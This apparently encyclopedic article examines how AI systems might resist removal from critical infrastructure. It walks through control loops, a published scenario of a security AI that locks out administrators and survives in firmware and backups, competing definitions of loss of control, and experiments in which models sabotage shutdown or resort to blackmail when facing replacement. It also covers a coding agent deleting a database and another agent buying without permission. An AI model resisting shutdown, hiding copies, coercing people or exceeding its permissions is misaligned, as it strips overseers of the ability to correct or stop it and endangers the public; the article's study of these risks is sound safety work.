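# AI systems that resist removal from critical infrastructure, and loss of control

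## How infrastructure is controlled, and what removing an AI from it involves

Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, transport and communications whose failure would seriously harm a country. The organizations that run these systems have relied on automation for decades, and many now use artificial intelligence (AI). Governments and researchers have therefore begun to ask what would happen if an AI system kept control of such equipment while people tried to take it away. No public record shows this happening. The available evidence consists of written scenarios and exercises, experiments on AI models, and an incident in which AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps, with little human direction) regained computer access after a clean-up. There are also analogies, such as blackouts, cyberattacks by people and an airliner whose automation kept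 overriding its pilots. Judging this evidence requires knowing how pumps and breakers are controlled, how directly AI is connected to that equipment today, and how much people would have to undo to remove an AI.

### From sensor to valve

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment, as distinct from office IT. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), published by the US government's standards institute, NIST, describes the control loop as the basic unit of OT. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target called the set point, and an actuator such as a valve, motor or breaker changes the process.

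A town's water tank might have a set point of 4 meters and a level sensor that reads 3.6 meters. The controller, typically a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller, calculates that the water is 0.4 meters too low and opens the inlet valve. It closes the valve when the water reaches 4 meters. This loop needs no human action and can run without an outside connection. Power systems follow the same sequence, but the sensor measures voltage or current and the actuator may be a breaker. These loops repeat on cycles from milliseconds to minutes, and NIST notes that people may be unable to meet the timing of some of them reliably.

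The operator supervises the loop, often from many miles away. A control center polls its remote sites at intervals (NIST gives 5 seconds and 60 seconds as examples) and displays the readings on a screen called the human-machine interface. The operator can use that screen to raise the tank's set point to 4.5 meters or order the valve shut. Some loops take their set points from other loops, so changing one set point near the top of the chain can move a good deal of equipment further down.

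A separate safety system acts when conditions become dangerous. In the tank example, a float switch near the rim might cut power to the supply pump whenever the water gets that high, whatever the controller is doing. Engineers call this a trip. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites typically have a much more elaborate version, the safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and actuators. Protective relays do a similar job on power grids, usually without needing instructions from the control center. Designers traditionally kept safety systems physically apart from ordinary controls so that a fault in one could not disable the other, though some newer designs let the two communicate or combine them in one device. Separation matters a lot with AI because a program that took over the control loop without being able to reach the safety system could interrupt a service, but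 would have a much harder time destroying the equipment.

### Loss of view and loss of control

If the operator's screen freezes, the tank may go on filling and emptying correctly, but nobody in the control center can tell, which is called loss of view. *Loss of View* (2020), an entry in a catalog of attack techniques that the US non-profit MITRE maintains, applies the term when the loss is sustained or permanent and someone has to go to the equipment to restart it or run it by hand.

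Loss of control is a different failure, in which the operator may see the level climbing past 4 meters and order the valve shut but get no response. MITRE's *Loss of Control* (2020) defines loss of control as a sustained condition in which operators cannot issue commands even after the malicious interference has subsided. MITRE's *Denial of Control* covers the temporary form, in which the process may keep running but not necessarily in the desired state.

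In 2026, attackers changed the passwords on internet-connected controllers at American water utilities, leaving the utilities unable to monitor or command equipment such as water towers and sewage lift stations. MITRE's account involves no AI system, so the case is only an analogy, but it is useful because a changed password still locks operators out after the intruder has gone.

NIST's list of possible incidents includes false readings sent to operators, which hide an unauthorized change or prompt a wrong response. The operator can then do harm even though the display and controls still work.

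Writers on AI use "loss of control" more broadly, for a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, and they disagree about how severe and lasting it must be. Either kind of loss can happen without the other. The water utilities lost control in the engineers' sense without any AI involved, and an AI could escape correction on an office network while every valve still responded to its operators. Some cases fall between the two senses. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Australian research agency CSIRO, describes an imagined case in which an AI assistant in a grid control room draws on a corrupted document and recommends an unsafe switching action. A tired operator, short of time, accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. The controls still work, but human judgment has weakened, which the review calls a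 failure of control authority.

### Where AI sits in 2026

Most of the AI that infrastructure operators have publicly described makes forecasts, handles planning or gives advice. The best official overview is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published in December 2025 with eight partner agencies from seven countries. It sorts AI uses by how close they are to the physical process. Predictive models, which learn from sensor data to spot failing equipment or estimate when it needs maintenance, typically run in the operational layers. Large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and many AI agents, typically run on business networks, sometimes using data exported from the plant.

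Forecasting is the most familiar use of AI in the power grid. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (ERCOT, 2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes machine learning as a way to make forecasts more accurate. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) found utilities using AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance. Planning departments also use AI. PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, has a tool called HyperQ that helps staff check applications to connect new power plants. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reported in December that ERCOT and MIT were working on machine learning for the same kind of planning. An error in any of these tools could be expensive, but their output still goes through a person before it affects equipment.

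ERCOT describes AI systems that give control-room operators recommendations in real time. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, July 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission was funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators as events unfold. Grid operators have adopted AI cautiously. *AI for the Grid*, an undated paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that most grid applications are at the pilot stage. It cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 70% of grid operators reported using AI for asset management and planning, but only 23% for daily operations such as load forecasting. The latter share may well have risen since. Operators in the survey said they preferred software in an advisory role, and PJM takes the same position. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, October 2026), its chief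 strategy officer wrote, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid."

AI directly controls some infrastructure on a small scale. According to CISA, some modern controllers run lightweight predictive models for jobs such as balancing loads, detecting anomalies or keeping a process in a safe state. These models perform narrow, fixed tasks and are far less capable than an agent that could plan around its own removal. There is very little public documentation of general-purpose models directly controlling valves, breakers or pumps. CISA and its partners say that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology, and that operators should limit active AI control without a human in the loop.

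This is less reassuring than it may look, because operators do not know about all the AI in their own organizations. Thapa and colleagues use the term "shadow AI" for tools that staff adopt without approval, logging or security review, for example to troubleshoot or write code. An engineer who pastes a chatbot's code into a controller gives the model some influence over the process without connecting the model to it. Manufacturers are also building AI into OT devices, and CISA expects more devices that can modify control on their own.

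How hard an AI would be to remove depends on where it sits in the network. CISA recommends designs that push data out of the operational technology (OT) network without giving the AI any standing access back in. If a forecasting model receives such a feed, the utility can cut the feed and lose only the forecast. An agent with an account inside the OT network would be much harder to remove.

### What removal has to cover

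Removal means ending all of an AI system's access to infrastructure, including access through any copies of it and any accounts or credentials it holds. Containment means only stopping the system from spreading or doing further harm, whether or not anyone has removed it. If the water utility had given an AI agent an account that could adjust the tank's set point, and now wanted to remove the agent, it would have five things to deal with.

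- The running program comes first. If the utility hosts the program, its own staff can stop it. If a vendor hosts it, or it came built into a device, they may have no switch of their own. CISA tells operators to settle in advance, by contract, the conditions under which they can disable AI features.
- Copies may exist for perfectly ordinary reasons. OT designers duplicate critical components so that a standby takes over when the main one fails, and backups preserve whatever was on the machine. Both habits protect the service, and both can bring back a program that someone has just deleted.
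- Accounts and credentials can outlive the program. Security specialists speak of persistence, which CISA describes as access that survives restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. A utility therefore has to find every account the agent used or created. That is far easier if it has followed CISA's advice to log the AI under an identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines.
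- Changed settings stay in force. If the agent had moved the set point from 4 meters to 5.5, the controller would go on filling the tank to 5.5 meters after the agent was gone. Alarm thresholds and control logic behave the same way.
- The job remains. Someone or something has to do whatever the AI was doing, and CISA asks operators to plan how they would bypass or replace it, with a route back to conventional automation or manual control.

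The changed settings may be the hardest of these to reverse in practice, because operators can't undo a change they don't know about. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. CISA lists longer recovery times as one effect of AI that people cannot explain, and recommends logging inputs, outputs and timestamps. A utility without such logs would have to check every setting the agent could have reached, or rebuild them all.

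### Restoring the service

Restarting an office program usually does no harm, but NIST warns that rebooting a component of operational technology (OT) is often unacceptable, because many processes run continuously and operators plan outages days or weeks ahead. An abrupt stop can itself cause damage. The German government reported in 2014 that an attack on a steel mill had led to the uncontrolled shutdown of a blast furnace, which caused physical damage. MITRE includes the case in its entry on loss of control.

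Ending the AI's access and restoring the service are separate tasks, and either can finish first. Crews might keep water flowing by hand while the agent still has accounts on the network, or they might remove the agent completely and still have no working controls and an empty tank. Connections between systems make restoring service a larger task. In an example from NIST, a microwave link used for grid control fails, which leads to a generator going offline, then a regional blackout, and then problems for water treatment and pipelines. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that people may struggle to understand a fault in a complex, tightly linked system, let alone interrupt it. Agents that act unpredictably and at machine speed would leave people less time to do either.

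Operators have four main ways to hold a service together or bring it back.

Isolation means disconnecting equipment or networks so that nothing outside can reach them. It can stop a remote program at once, but it may also prevent the control center from monitoring the equipment or sending it commands. MITRE therefore recommends a separate backup channel for both.

Manual operation means people run the equipment by hand or with local controls. The aluminum producer Norsk Hydro switched to it after the LockerGoga malware hit some of its production systems. NIST advises designing systems to step down gradually from full automation, to an emergency mode with more human involvement, to no automation. Manual operation depends on staff who still know how to run the equipment, and CISA warns that reliance on AI can erode those skills. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists a New York audit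 of utilities that found risk in a "growing dependency" on AI. CISA's guidance is voluntary, but binding rules in some sectors require a fallback.

Rebuilding from a known-good state means wiping affected machines and reinstalling software and settings from a copy that people trust to be free of tampering. MITRE calls such copies "gold-copy" backups and advises keeping them separate from the corporate network. The copy has to predate the first unwanted change, so the utility needs to know roughly when that change happened.

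Black start means restarting a power grid after a total blackout without electricity from outside. Most large power stations need electricity to start, so engineers begin with the few that can start alone, often hydroelectric plants or units with their own small generators. They use these to energize a section of the network, start more stations from it, and reconnect customers in steps, keeping supply and demand in balance.

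## A published scenario of an AI that resists removal, tested against definitions of loss of control

A short scenario called CyberChain Reaction describes an AI that people cannot get off their systems. Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND, an American think tank, published it in July 2025 in *Not Just Superintelligence*, a post on the Substack of RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most mental work.) Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, later quoted the scenario in a report on loss of control, classified it and estimated its cost. Whether it counts as loss of control depends a good deal on whose definition one uses.

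### How the scenario runs

Organizations quickly adopt an AI that sharply reduces security incidents, and by 2027 it operates across many sectors. In 2028 it starts to pursue "perfect security." It floods staff with alerts and acts before they can respond. Because it counts human delay as a risk, it locks administrators out. The restrictions disrupt government, banking, health care and transport. When people try to shut the AI down, it classifies the attempts as threats and revokes more privileges. Hospitals and ports barely function. People lose trust in AI and pull systems offline, but the AI is in backups and firmware (software built into a device, which usually survives a reinstall of everything else), and it "resists removal." Recovery is slow because staff are few and nobody can access the records, and the United States turns to other countries for aid.

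No one in the scenario intends harm, and Kalra and Boudreaux describe the AI as unaware that it is undermining the country's core functions. Its resistance seems to come directly from its objective, because a system built to stop people from disabling defenses will also stop its owners from doing so, unless someone has made an exception for them.

Kalra and Boudreaux leave out many details an engineer would ask about, most importantly how the AI got into the firmware and backups. Their wording fits two explanations. A vendor may have built the AI into devices, and routine backups may have copied it along with everything else. In that case, "resists removal" may only mean that the software comes back whenever someone restores a machine. Alternatively, the AI may have placed copies there itself once people began to remove it, which would take far more capability and be far more worrying.

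Kalra and Boudreaux also do not explain who gave the AI authority over administrators' accounts, whether anyone kept an emergency account outside its reach, or what broke at the ports and hospitals. A hospital can slow down badly because nobody can log in, even if every pump and breaker still works. The scenario mentions no valves, breakers or other industrial equipment, so it might involve no loss of control in the engineers' sense that MITRE uses. It also does not mention manual operation, how long the disruption lasted, or whether or how people eventually cleaned the firmware.

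### Which definitions cover it

Stix and colleagues found no agreed definition of loss of control, either in writing about AI or in older industries. In car safety, for example, the term can mean a skid that takes the car off the driver's intended path. Several definitions matter for policy. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the AI Act, has one. The *International AI Safety Report*, by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, included one in 2025 and changed it in 2026. US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal put a much longer one in a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) has another.

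The table shows how each definition applies to CyberChain Reaction and to a real incident that Stix and colleagues use as a test. In that incident, a coding agent deleted a production database after its user had told it not to change anything.

| Definition | What it takes | CyberChain Reaction | Deleted database |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Yes | Yes if read literally, but probably not as intended |
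| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | General-purpose AI operates outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control" | Yes during the lockout, arguable afterward | No |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | The same, but regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible" | Yes, because of the cost | No |
| Somani and colleagues (RAND) | Human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results | Yes | Probably not |
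| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | An AI departs from its instructions, rules, scope or intended goals, or subverts oversight or shutdown | Yes | Yes |

The Code's definition is broad because of the word "or." Read literally, it is met when people cannot do any one of three things: direct an AI, modify it or shut it down. In CyberChain Reaction, people cannot do any of them. The user of the coding agent could modify it and shut it down but could not reliably direct it, which is enough on the literal reading. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant this. The Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, and the deletion of one database meets neither condition. Their argument seems right, but it relies on the text around the definition, so anyone who quotes the definition alone will be using a much wider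 concept.

The 2025 Safety Report's definition is hard to apply to CyberChain Reaction. Stix and colleagues count the scenario as a match because the AI keeps operating outside any human's control. But people in the story do pull systems offline, which is a path of sorts to regaining control. Administrators could not know during the lockout whether this would work, while an investigator a year later would know that it had mostly worked. The same event could therefore meet the definition while it was happening but not in hindsight.

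The 2026 wording largely avoids this problem because its test is how costly it would be to regain control. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts it partly for that reason. If regaining control is extremely costly, people need a plan for doing so, but if it is impossible, they can only prevent the situation from arising. He also reads the wording as limited to incidents that pose a catastrophic or existential risk. The report's definition does not specify how costly "extremely costly" is, or for whom. A month without working pumps could ruin a town but hardly show up in national statistics, and on Gruetzemacher's reading it would not count as loss of control.

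RAND's definition, which Stix and colleagues also quote, requires both a failure of oversight and potentially catastrophic consequences. The coding agent's user had failed to constrain it, but losing one database is rarely a catastrophe, though it could be if the database belonged to a hospital.

The senators' bill has the broadest of the five definitions. It lists several kinds of behavior, including acting against an operator's instructions, and any one of them is enough to count as loss of control. Harm to humanity appears only in a catch-all phrase at the end. The definition would therefore cover another case from Stix and colleagues, in which OpenAI's agent Operator bought something after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. This breadth may suit the bill's purpose, which is to have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely such incidents are, but it would be much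 less suitable for a law that triggered emergency powers.

Some definitions are stricter than any in the table. The Gladstone Action Plan, a 2024 report written for the US State Department, limits "loss of control" to cases where an AI is so capable that it escapes every human effort to contain its impact. The CyberChain Reaction scenario probably wouldn't meet that definition, because taking systems offline eventually helps to some extent.

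The Code, both versions of the Safety Report and RAND's definition all concern general-purpose AI, but as of 2026 the AI models that directly control industrial equipment are mostly small and built for one task. If a utility's operators became unable to override one of these models, only the bill's definition would clearly cover the event.

For a utility that wants to remove an AI, the Code's definition is probably the most useful of these, because staff can check separately whether they can still direct, modify and shut down the system. It doesn't measure how bad or lasting the problem is, but the 2026 Safety Report's test of cost partly does.

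### Misuse and ordinary failure

The Safety Report's phrase "outside of anyone's control" excludes most misuse. If a criminal uses an AI agent to lock a water company out of its pumps, the company has lost control of the pumps, but the agent is still doing what the criminal wants. In principle the police could end the attack by making the criminal call it off.

The line between misuse and loss of control can blur. Bengio points out in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* that a person could deliberately give an AI the goal of preserving itself, for instance to advance an ideology. That would be misuse while the AI still obeyed its operator. If the AI then ignored the operator too, it would be loss of control, and the water company might be unable to tell that anything had changed. Misuse can therefore cause loss of control, and someone can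 know that a person started an incident without knowing whether that person can stop it.

An ordinary failure also differs from loss of control in that people can still stop it. Suppose a model misreads a sensor and opens the inlet valve on a full water tank. If the operator closes the valve and disables the model, this is an ordinary fault. It becomes loss of control only if those actions no longer work. The cause can be equally mundane in both cases. Stix and colleagues accept that a loss of control could begin with misalignment, meaning that the AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, or with what they call a pure malfunction.

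Gruetzemacher divides loss of control into adversarial cases, in which an AI deliberately undermines human control, and accidental ones, which arise from the way systems and institutions fit together. CyberChain Reaction is hard to place in either category. The AI has no plan to take power, which makes the case look accidental. But the distinction matters to Gruetzemacher in practice because an adversary adapts to whatever people do, while an accident tends to stop once someone breaks the connections that feed it. Since the AI in the scenario responds to shutdown attempts by revoking more privileges, responders would have to treat it as an adversary whether or not it intended anything.

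### Apollo's twelve scenarios and three degrees

Because definitions had not settled the matter, Stix and colleagues looked for accounts of loss of control in 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They kept scenarios that explained in some detail how an outcome came about and fit at least one of four definitions: those in the EU Code, the bill, the 2025 Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda whose wording is nearly the same as the Safety Report's. Forty scenarios met both criteria, and 12 of them described an outcome specific enough for the team to estimate its economic cost. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two end in engineered pandemics and two concern the disruption of critical infrastructure. The rest cover war, cybercrime, economic collapse and the manipulation of people.

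According to the report's appendix, the 12 scenarios come from only eight works, so they are not all independent. Both infrastructure scenarios come from the same post by Kalra and Boudreaux, so the search of 130 works found only one publication with a scenario about AI and infrastructure whose cost could be estimated.

Its other infrastructure story, Scenario 1, is in some ways closer to the subject. Unlike in CyberChain Reaction, AI controls physical equipment. American utilities hand much of the grid to AI systems that turn out to be optimizing for the wrong target. The systems impose longer and more frequent blackouts to balance supply and demand. Consumers buy batteries, which raises demand further, and the systems respond by controlling power plants and throttling battery production. By 2028 some of them block human intervention entirely. Nations then remove AI from critical infrastructure,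 which worsens public services.

From the 12 scenarios Stix and colleagues derived three degrees.

- *Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are relatively easy to contain. The deleted database belongs here.
- *Bounded loss of control* covers events that cause great damage and are difficult, but possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here, including both infrastructure ones.
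- *Strict loss of control* covers events that are as severe as possible and permanent, such as human extinction. The other four scenarios belong here.

Events in the Bounded category can be enormous, despite its name. The team sets the lower limit at economic losses of about $1.4 billion and the upper limit at an existential catastrophe, but they stress that none of the boundaries are exact. They also argue that a Deviation should not count as loss of control, since none of their 12 scenarios fell below the lower limit.

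That last step is weak, because the sample probably lacks small events more because of what writers find worth describing than because of what the term means. Stix and colleagues chose works that reflect on the implications and threats of future AI progress, and people who write such works rarely invent small accidents. The requirement for a cost estimate also biases the sample, for example toward extinction, whose cost is unusually easy to estimate, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge. This may explain why extinction makes up a third of the list.

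The lower limit is also a problem for infrastructure. It comes from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, a 2011 exercise led by the US Department of Homeland Security to decide which events count as national. The assessment used several limits, including $1 billion for cyberattacks on data and $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Stix and colleagues adopted the $1 billion limit and adjusted it for inflation. If an AI shut down a region's water supply and caused $300 million in losses, the event would be well above the 2011 limit for infrastructure, but Stix and colleagues would classify it as Deviation, along with the deleted database.

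### What the infrastructure scenarios would cost

Stix and colleagues estimate that the blackouts in Scenario 1 would cost $2.26 trillion. They assume that 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union would go unmet for three months. The low estimate is about 82 million megawatt-hours at $10,000 each, or $820 billion (misprinted in their appendix as $0.82 billion). The high estimate is about 246 million megawatt-hours at $15,000 each, or $3.69 trillion. The $2.26 trillion figure is the average of the two. The values per megawatt-hour come from a study of the Texas grid and are for outages of 8 to 16 hours, so applying them to three months of blackouts on two continents is a large extrapolation.

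The estimated cost of CyberChain Reaction is $13.3 trillion, but the basis for this figure is much shakier. The team compared the scenario with two hurricanes and estimated what each would have cost if it had struck the entire United States. Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York and New Jersey in 2012, gives a lower figure of $1.28 trillion. Hurricane Maria caused damage equal to 87% of Puerto Rico's annual economic output in 2017, and the same share of American output is $25.4 trillion. Again they took the average. But the upper figure is about 20 times the lower one, so the choice of average matters. The geometric mean, which gives both figures equal weight in proportional terms, is only $5.7 trillion. Hurricanes also wreck buildings and power lines, whereas the scenario mentions no physical destruction. The estimate supports little more than the claim that the cost would be in the trillions.

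To place the scenarios on a graph, the team converted dollars into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

On this logarithmic scale, a loss of $1 scores 0, and a loss of $550 trillion, roughly the paper's estimate for human extinction, scores 100. The base-10 logarithm of 5.5 × 10¹⁴ is 14.74, so each tenfold increase in loss adds about 6.8 points. The logarithm of the $1.4 billion limit is 9.146, so the limit scores about 62 (100 × 9.146 / 14.74).

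| Loss | What it stands for | log₁₀ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4 billion | Limit between Deviation and Bounded | 9.146 | 62 |
| $3 billion | Cheapest scenario in the appendix | 9.477 | 64 |
| $30 billion | Cheapest scenario according to the notes on method | 10.477 | 71 |
| $2.26 trillion | Scenario 1, blackouts | 12.354 | 84 |
| $13.3 trillion | CyberChain Reaction | 13.124 | 89 |

The table shows that the report is inconsistent about the lowest cost among its scenarios. The notes on method give $30 billion, but the appendix lists a $3 billion scenario in which an AI steals from financial systems, and another at $6.32 billion. Both are still above the limit, so the classification does not change.

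The scores also depend on where the scale begins. With zero at $1, Deviation takes up 62% of each axis. If zero were at $1 million, the same $1.4 billion limit would score 36 instead of 62. The scenarios would stay in the same order, but their apparent closeness to extinction would change.

A more serious problem is that the graph uses the same dollar figure for both axes. One axis is severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly. The other is persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Stix and colleagues argue that events which are harder to stop last longer and that longer events cost more, and they cite evidence from blackouts, heatwaves and recessions. They concede that the two measures are not always equivalent, but consider them close enough for the scenarios on the graph.

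This seems wrong for removal in particular, as two invented cases show. In the first, a faulty AI blacks out half a country for an afternoon, causing $30 billion in losses, and an engineer permanently disables it the same day. It scores 71 for both severity and persistence, which makes it a Bounded loss of control, a category that is supposed to be difficult to contain. In the second, an AI survives in a hospital group's backups for three years, comes back after every attempt to delete it, and costs $1 billion in total. It scores 61 on both axes, which makes it a Deviation, a category that is supposed to be relatively easy to contain.

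The team's definition of persistence is better than their measurement of it. The definition covers how hard it is to stop the AI from doing further harm and how hard it is to interrupt the harmful process it has already started. These correspond closely to removing the AI and restoring the service, both of which could be measured in days.

### Warning levels

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed a different kind of scale in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). The paper borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven warning signs, including deception, self-preserving behavior and the unauthorized acquisition of resources, and defines six levels by where the signs appear and what harm follows.

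At Level 0 nobody has seen any of the signs. At Level 1 they appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 means isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several research findings that point to the same sign. Level 3 means a consistent pattern across different deployments. At Level 4 incidents are widespread and have done measurable harm, or AI systems are undermining safety mechanisms. At Level 5 containment and other controls have failed, corrective measures do not work, and the harm is on a national scale. Level 5 also applies if an AI has pursued misaligned goals with effects cascading through critical infrastructure. The scheme marks a point beyond which people cannot return systems to a safe state without destructive measures.

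By the end, the CyberChain Reaction scenario fits Level 5. An AI with a badly chosen objective has disrupted hospitals, ports and banks, which meets the condition about cascading effects. It is less clear that the scenario meets the condition about corrective measures, since taking systems offline has some effect. Earlier in 2028, when the AI first locks administrators out, the scenario fits Level 4.

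The scale works less well for the year before, 2027. The warning levels are based on how AI systems behave, and that year the AI is behaving well, so it would not raise the level. But it is also present in many sectors by then, which leaves people exposed. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the report by Stix and colleagues, calls this a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has, or could get, enough capability and access that a single malfunction could cause a loss of control. A utility would therefore also need to track how much its AI systems could do if their behavior changed.

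The levels also combine conditions that count incidents worldwide with conditions that describe how severe a particular case is. If an AI took control of one city's water system and nothing similar had happened elsewhere, the case would fit Level 2, an isolated incident, based on the number of incidents, but at least Level 4 based on the damage and the undermined safety mechanisms. The higher level should probably apply, since a single condition can be enough to reach a level, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues designed the scale to monitor risk in general and do not address such conflicts. They also decline to estimate the current level.

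### Three reasons removal can fail

A common response to worries about AI is that computers can be switched off. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that switching off a model is a practical and effective safeguard in many settings. It works when people can recognize the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and stop those components without creating a greater hazard. CyberChain Reaction involves several obstacles at once, which should be considered separately because they call for different remedies.

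The AI may act to prevent its own removal, as it does in the scenario when it revokes the privileges of people who try to shut it down. Many researchers expect such behavior from capable systems because staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so an AI could come to protect itself without being asked to. Sienicki and Sienicki treat this claim as conditional. Whether continued operation is useful to a system depends on its objective and the constraints around it, so a capable AI will not necessarily resist. One way to look for resistance in a particular AI is to see whether its behavior changes when people try to remove it.

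The AI may be somewhere people have not looked. This can happen without any resistance from the AI, for example if a copy remains in a forgotten backup. Sienicki and Sienicki add that what people need to stop is often a process that spans several models, organizations and automated steps, so shutting down one of them may leave the rest running. A complete inventory would solve this problem, but it would do little against an AI that made new copies as fast as people found the old ones. In a real incident, responders may not know which problem they have, even after a clean-up that appears successful. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents regained access after such a clean-up.

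Gruetzemacher divides incident response into containing the threat and neutralizing it, and warns that relaxing containment before neutralizing the threat puts everyone back where they started. In CyberChain Reaction, pulling systems offline contains the AI. But if it remains in the firmware, any machine that people reconnect could restart the problem, which may be one reason recovery is so slow.

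People may also depend on the AI too much to switch it off, as Sienicki and Sienicki argue. Their argument is roughly that an organization gives an AI a job that an essential service needs, then over the years loses its other ways of doing that job, as staff leave or forget their skills and nobody maintains the old system. The managers still have the legal authority and physical access to switch the AI off, but doing so would certainly disrupt the service at once, while the danger of leaving it on is usually neither certain nor immediate. So they leave it on, and their control has weakened even though the AI did nothing to weaken it.

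The argument depends on whether organizations lose their alternatives. Sienicki and Sienicki do not think this is inevitable. Independent fallbacks, staff who keep their skills and tested procedures for switching over would all make removal easier. For most infrastructure in 2026 the argument has limited force, since a grid operator that lost its AI forecasts would forecast less accurately but could still run the grid. The argument would become stronger if AI took over work that people then stopped practicing. That seems to have happened in Scenario 1, where people succeed in removing the AI from critical infrastructure and the services it ran deteriorate.

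The definitions disagree on whether an organization that could shut down an AI but chooses not to has lost control of it. Under the EU Code it has not, because it can still shut the model down. Under the 2026 Safety Report it might have, because regaining control would be extremely costly. Gruetzemacher explicitly counts long overdependence as a form of accidental loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report a similar distinction from Bengio, between active loss of control, in which the AI undermines human control, and passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. CyberChain Reaction arguably contains both, with passive loss of control in 2027 preparing the way for active loss of control in 2028.

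The reasons also interact. Sienicki and Sienicki note that duplicate equipment can keep essential functions going during a shutdown, but that extra copies of the system being shut down make it harder to stop. If a water company's standby controller runs the same AI as the main one, the company has to remove the AI from both and has no fallback while it does so. The standby would have to work without the AI, and staff would have to use it often enough to know that it works.

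## Experiments on whether AI models resist shutdown

Researchers have tested whether AI models will act to prevent their own removal, mostly in the simple case where someone switches a model off in the middle of a job. They look for shutdown resistance, which is behavior that prevents or delays the shutdown. In 2025, several leading models often resisted in artificial settings. The models that outside researchers tested in 2026 mostly stopped when asked, though none stopped every time. For infrastructure, the causes of resistance matter as much as how often it happens, because an operator can rewrite an unclear instruction but can't easily change what a model learned to pursue in training.

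### Palisade's math problems

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an American nonprofit that studies risky AI behavior, published the best-known experiment in 2025. They gave 13 models a series of math problems, which each model requested one at a time by running a command. Partway through, they told the model that its next request would shut down the machine it was working on, which would prevent it from finishing the series.

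A run counted as resistance only if the model interfered with the shutdown and so could keep working. Runs in which the model hesitated or looked around before allowing the shutdown did not count. Palisade ran each condition 1,000 times, according to a replication that BlueDot, which teaches AI safety courses, published after a one-week research sprint.

The philosopher David Thorstad reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when nobody had told them to allow it. When the user's message told them to allow it, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task lowered Grok 4's rate only to 67%. A statement that shutdown outranked every other instruction lowered it to 2%.

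Palisade also found more resistance when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes, than when it was in the user's message. A utility deploying an agent would naturally put such a rule in the system prompt. With the instruction there, OpenAI's smaller o4-mini resisted in 23.4% of Palisade's runs and in about 15% of the 100 runs in BlueDot's replication. The gap is a little larger than chance would usually produce, but the replication confirms that the behavior was not specific to Palisade's setup.

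Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* later tested shutdown resistance with a robot dog. A model steered the dog on patrol around a room with a red shutdown button and could see through the dog's camera. After seeing a person press the button, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. With only ten physical trials, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so it doesn't show that models resist shutdown less often in the physical world. In simulation, telling the model to allow shutdown made resistance rarer but didn't eliminate it.

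The button shut the robot down only at its next action. A float switch that cuts power to a pump directly would have no such delay.

### Anthropic's replacement test

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested what models do when they face replacement. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave 16 models a harmless business goal and access to a fictional company's email. The emails revealed that a supervisor was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. The team counted how often the model resorted to blackmail.

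Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In these runs, the company was both replacing the model and abandoning the goal the model had been given. When Lynch and colleagues removed both pressures, blackmail almost disappeared. Explicitly instructing the models not to behave this way reduced the rate a lot, but not to zero.

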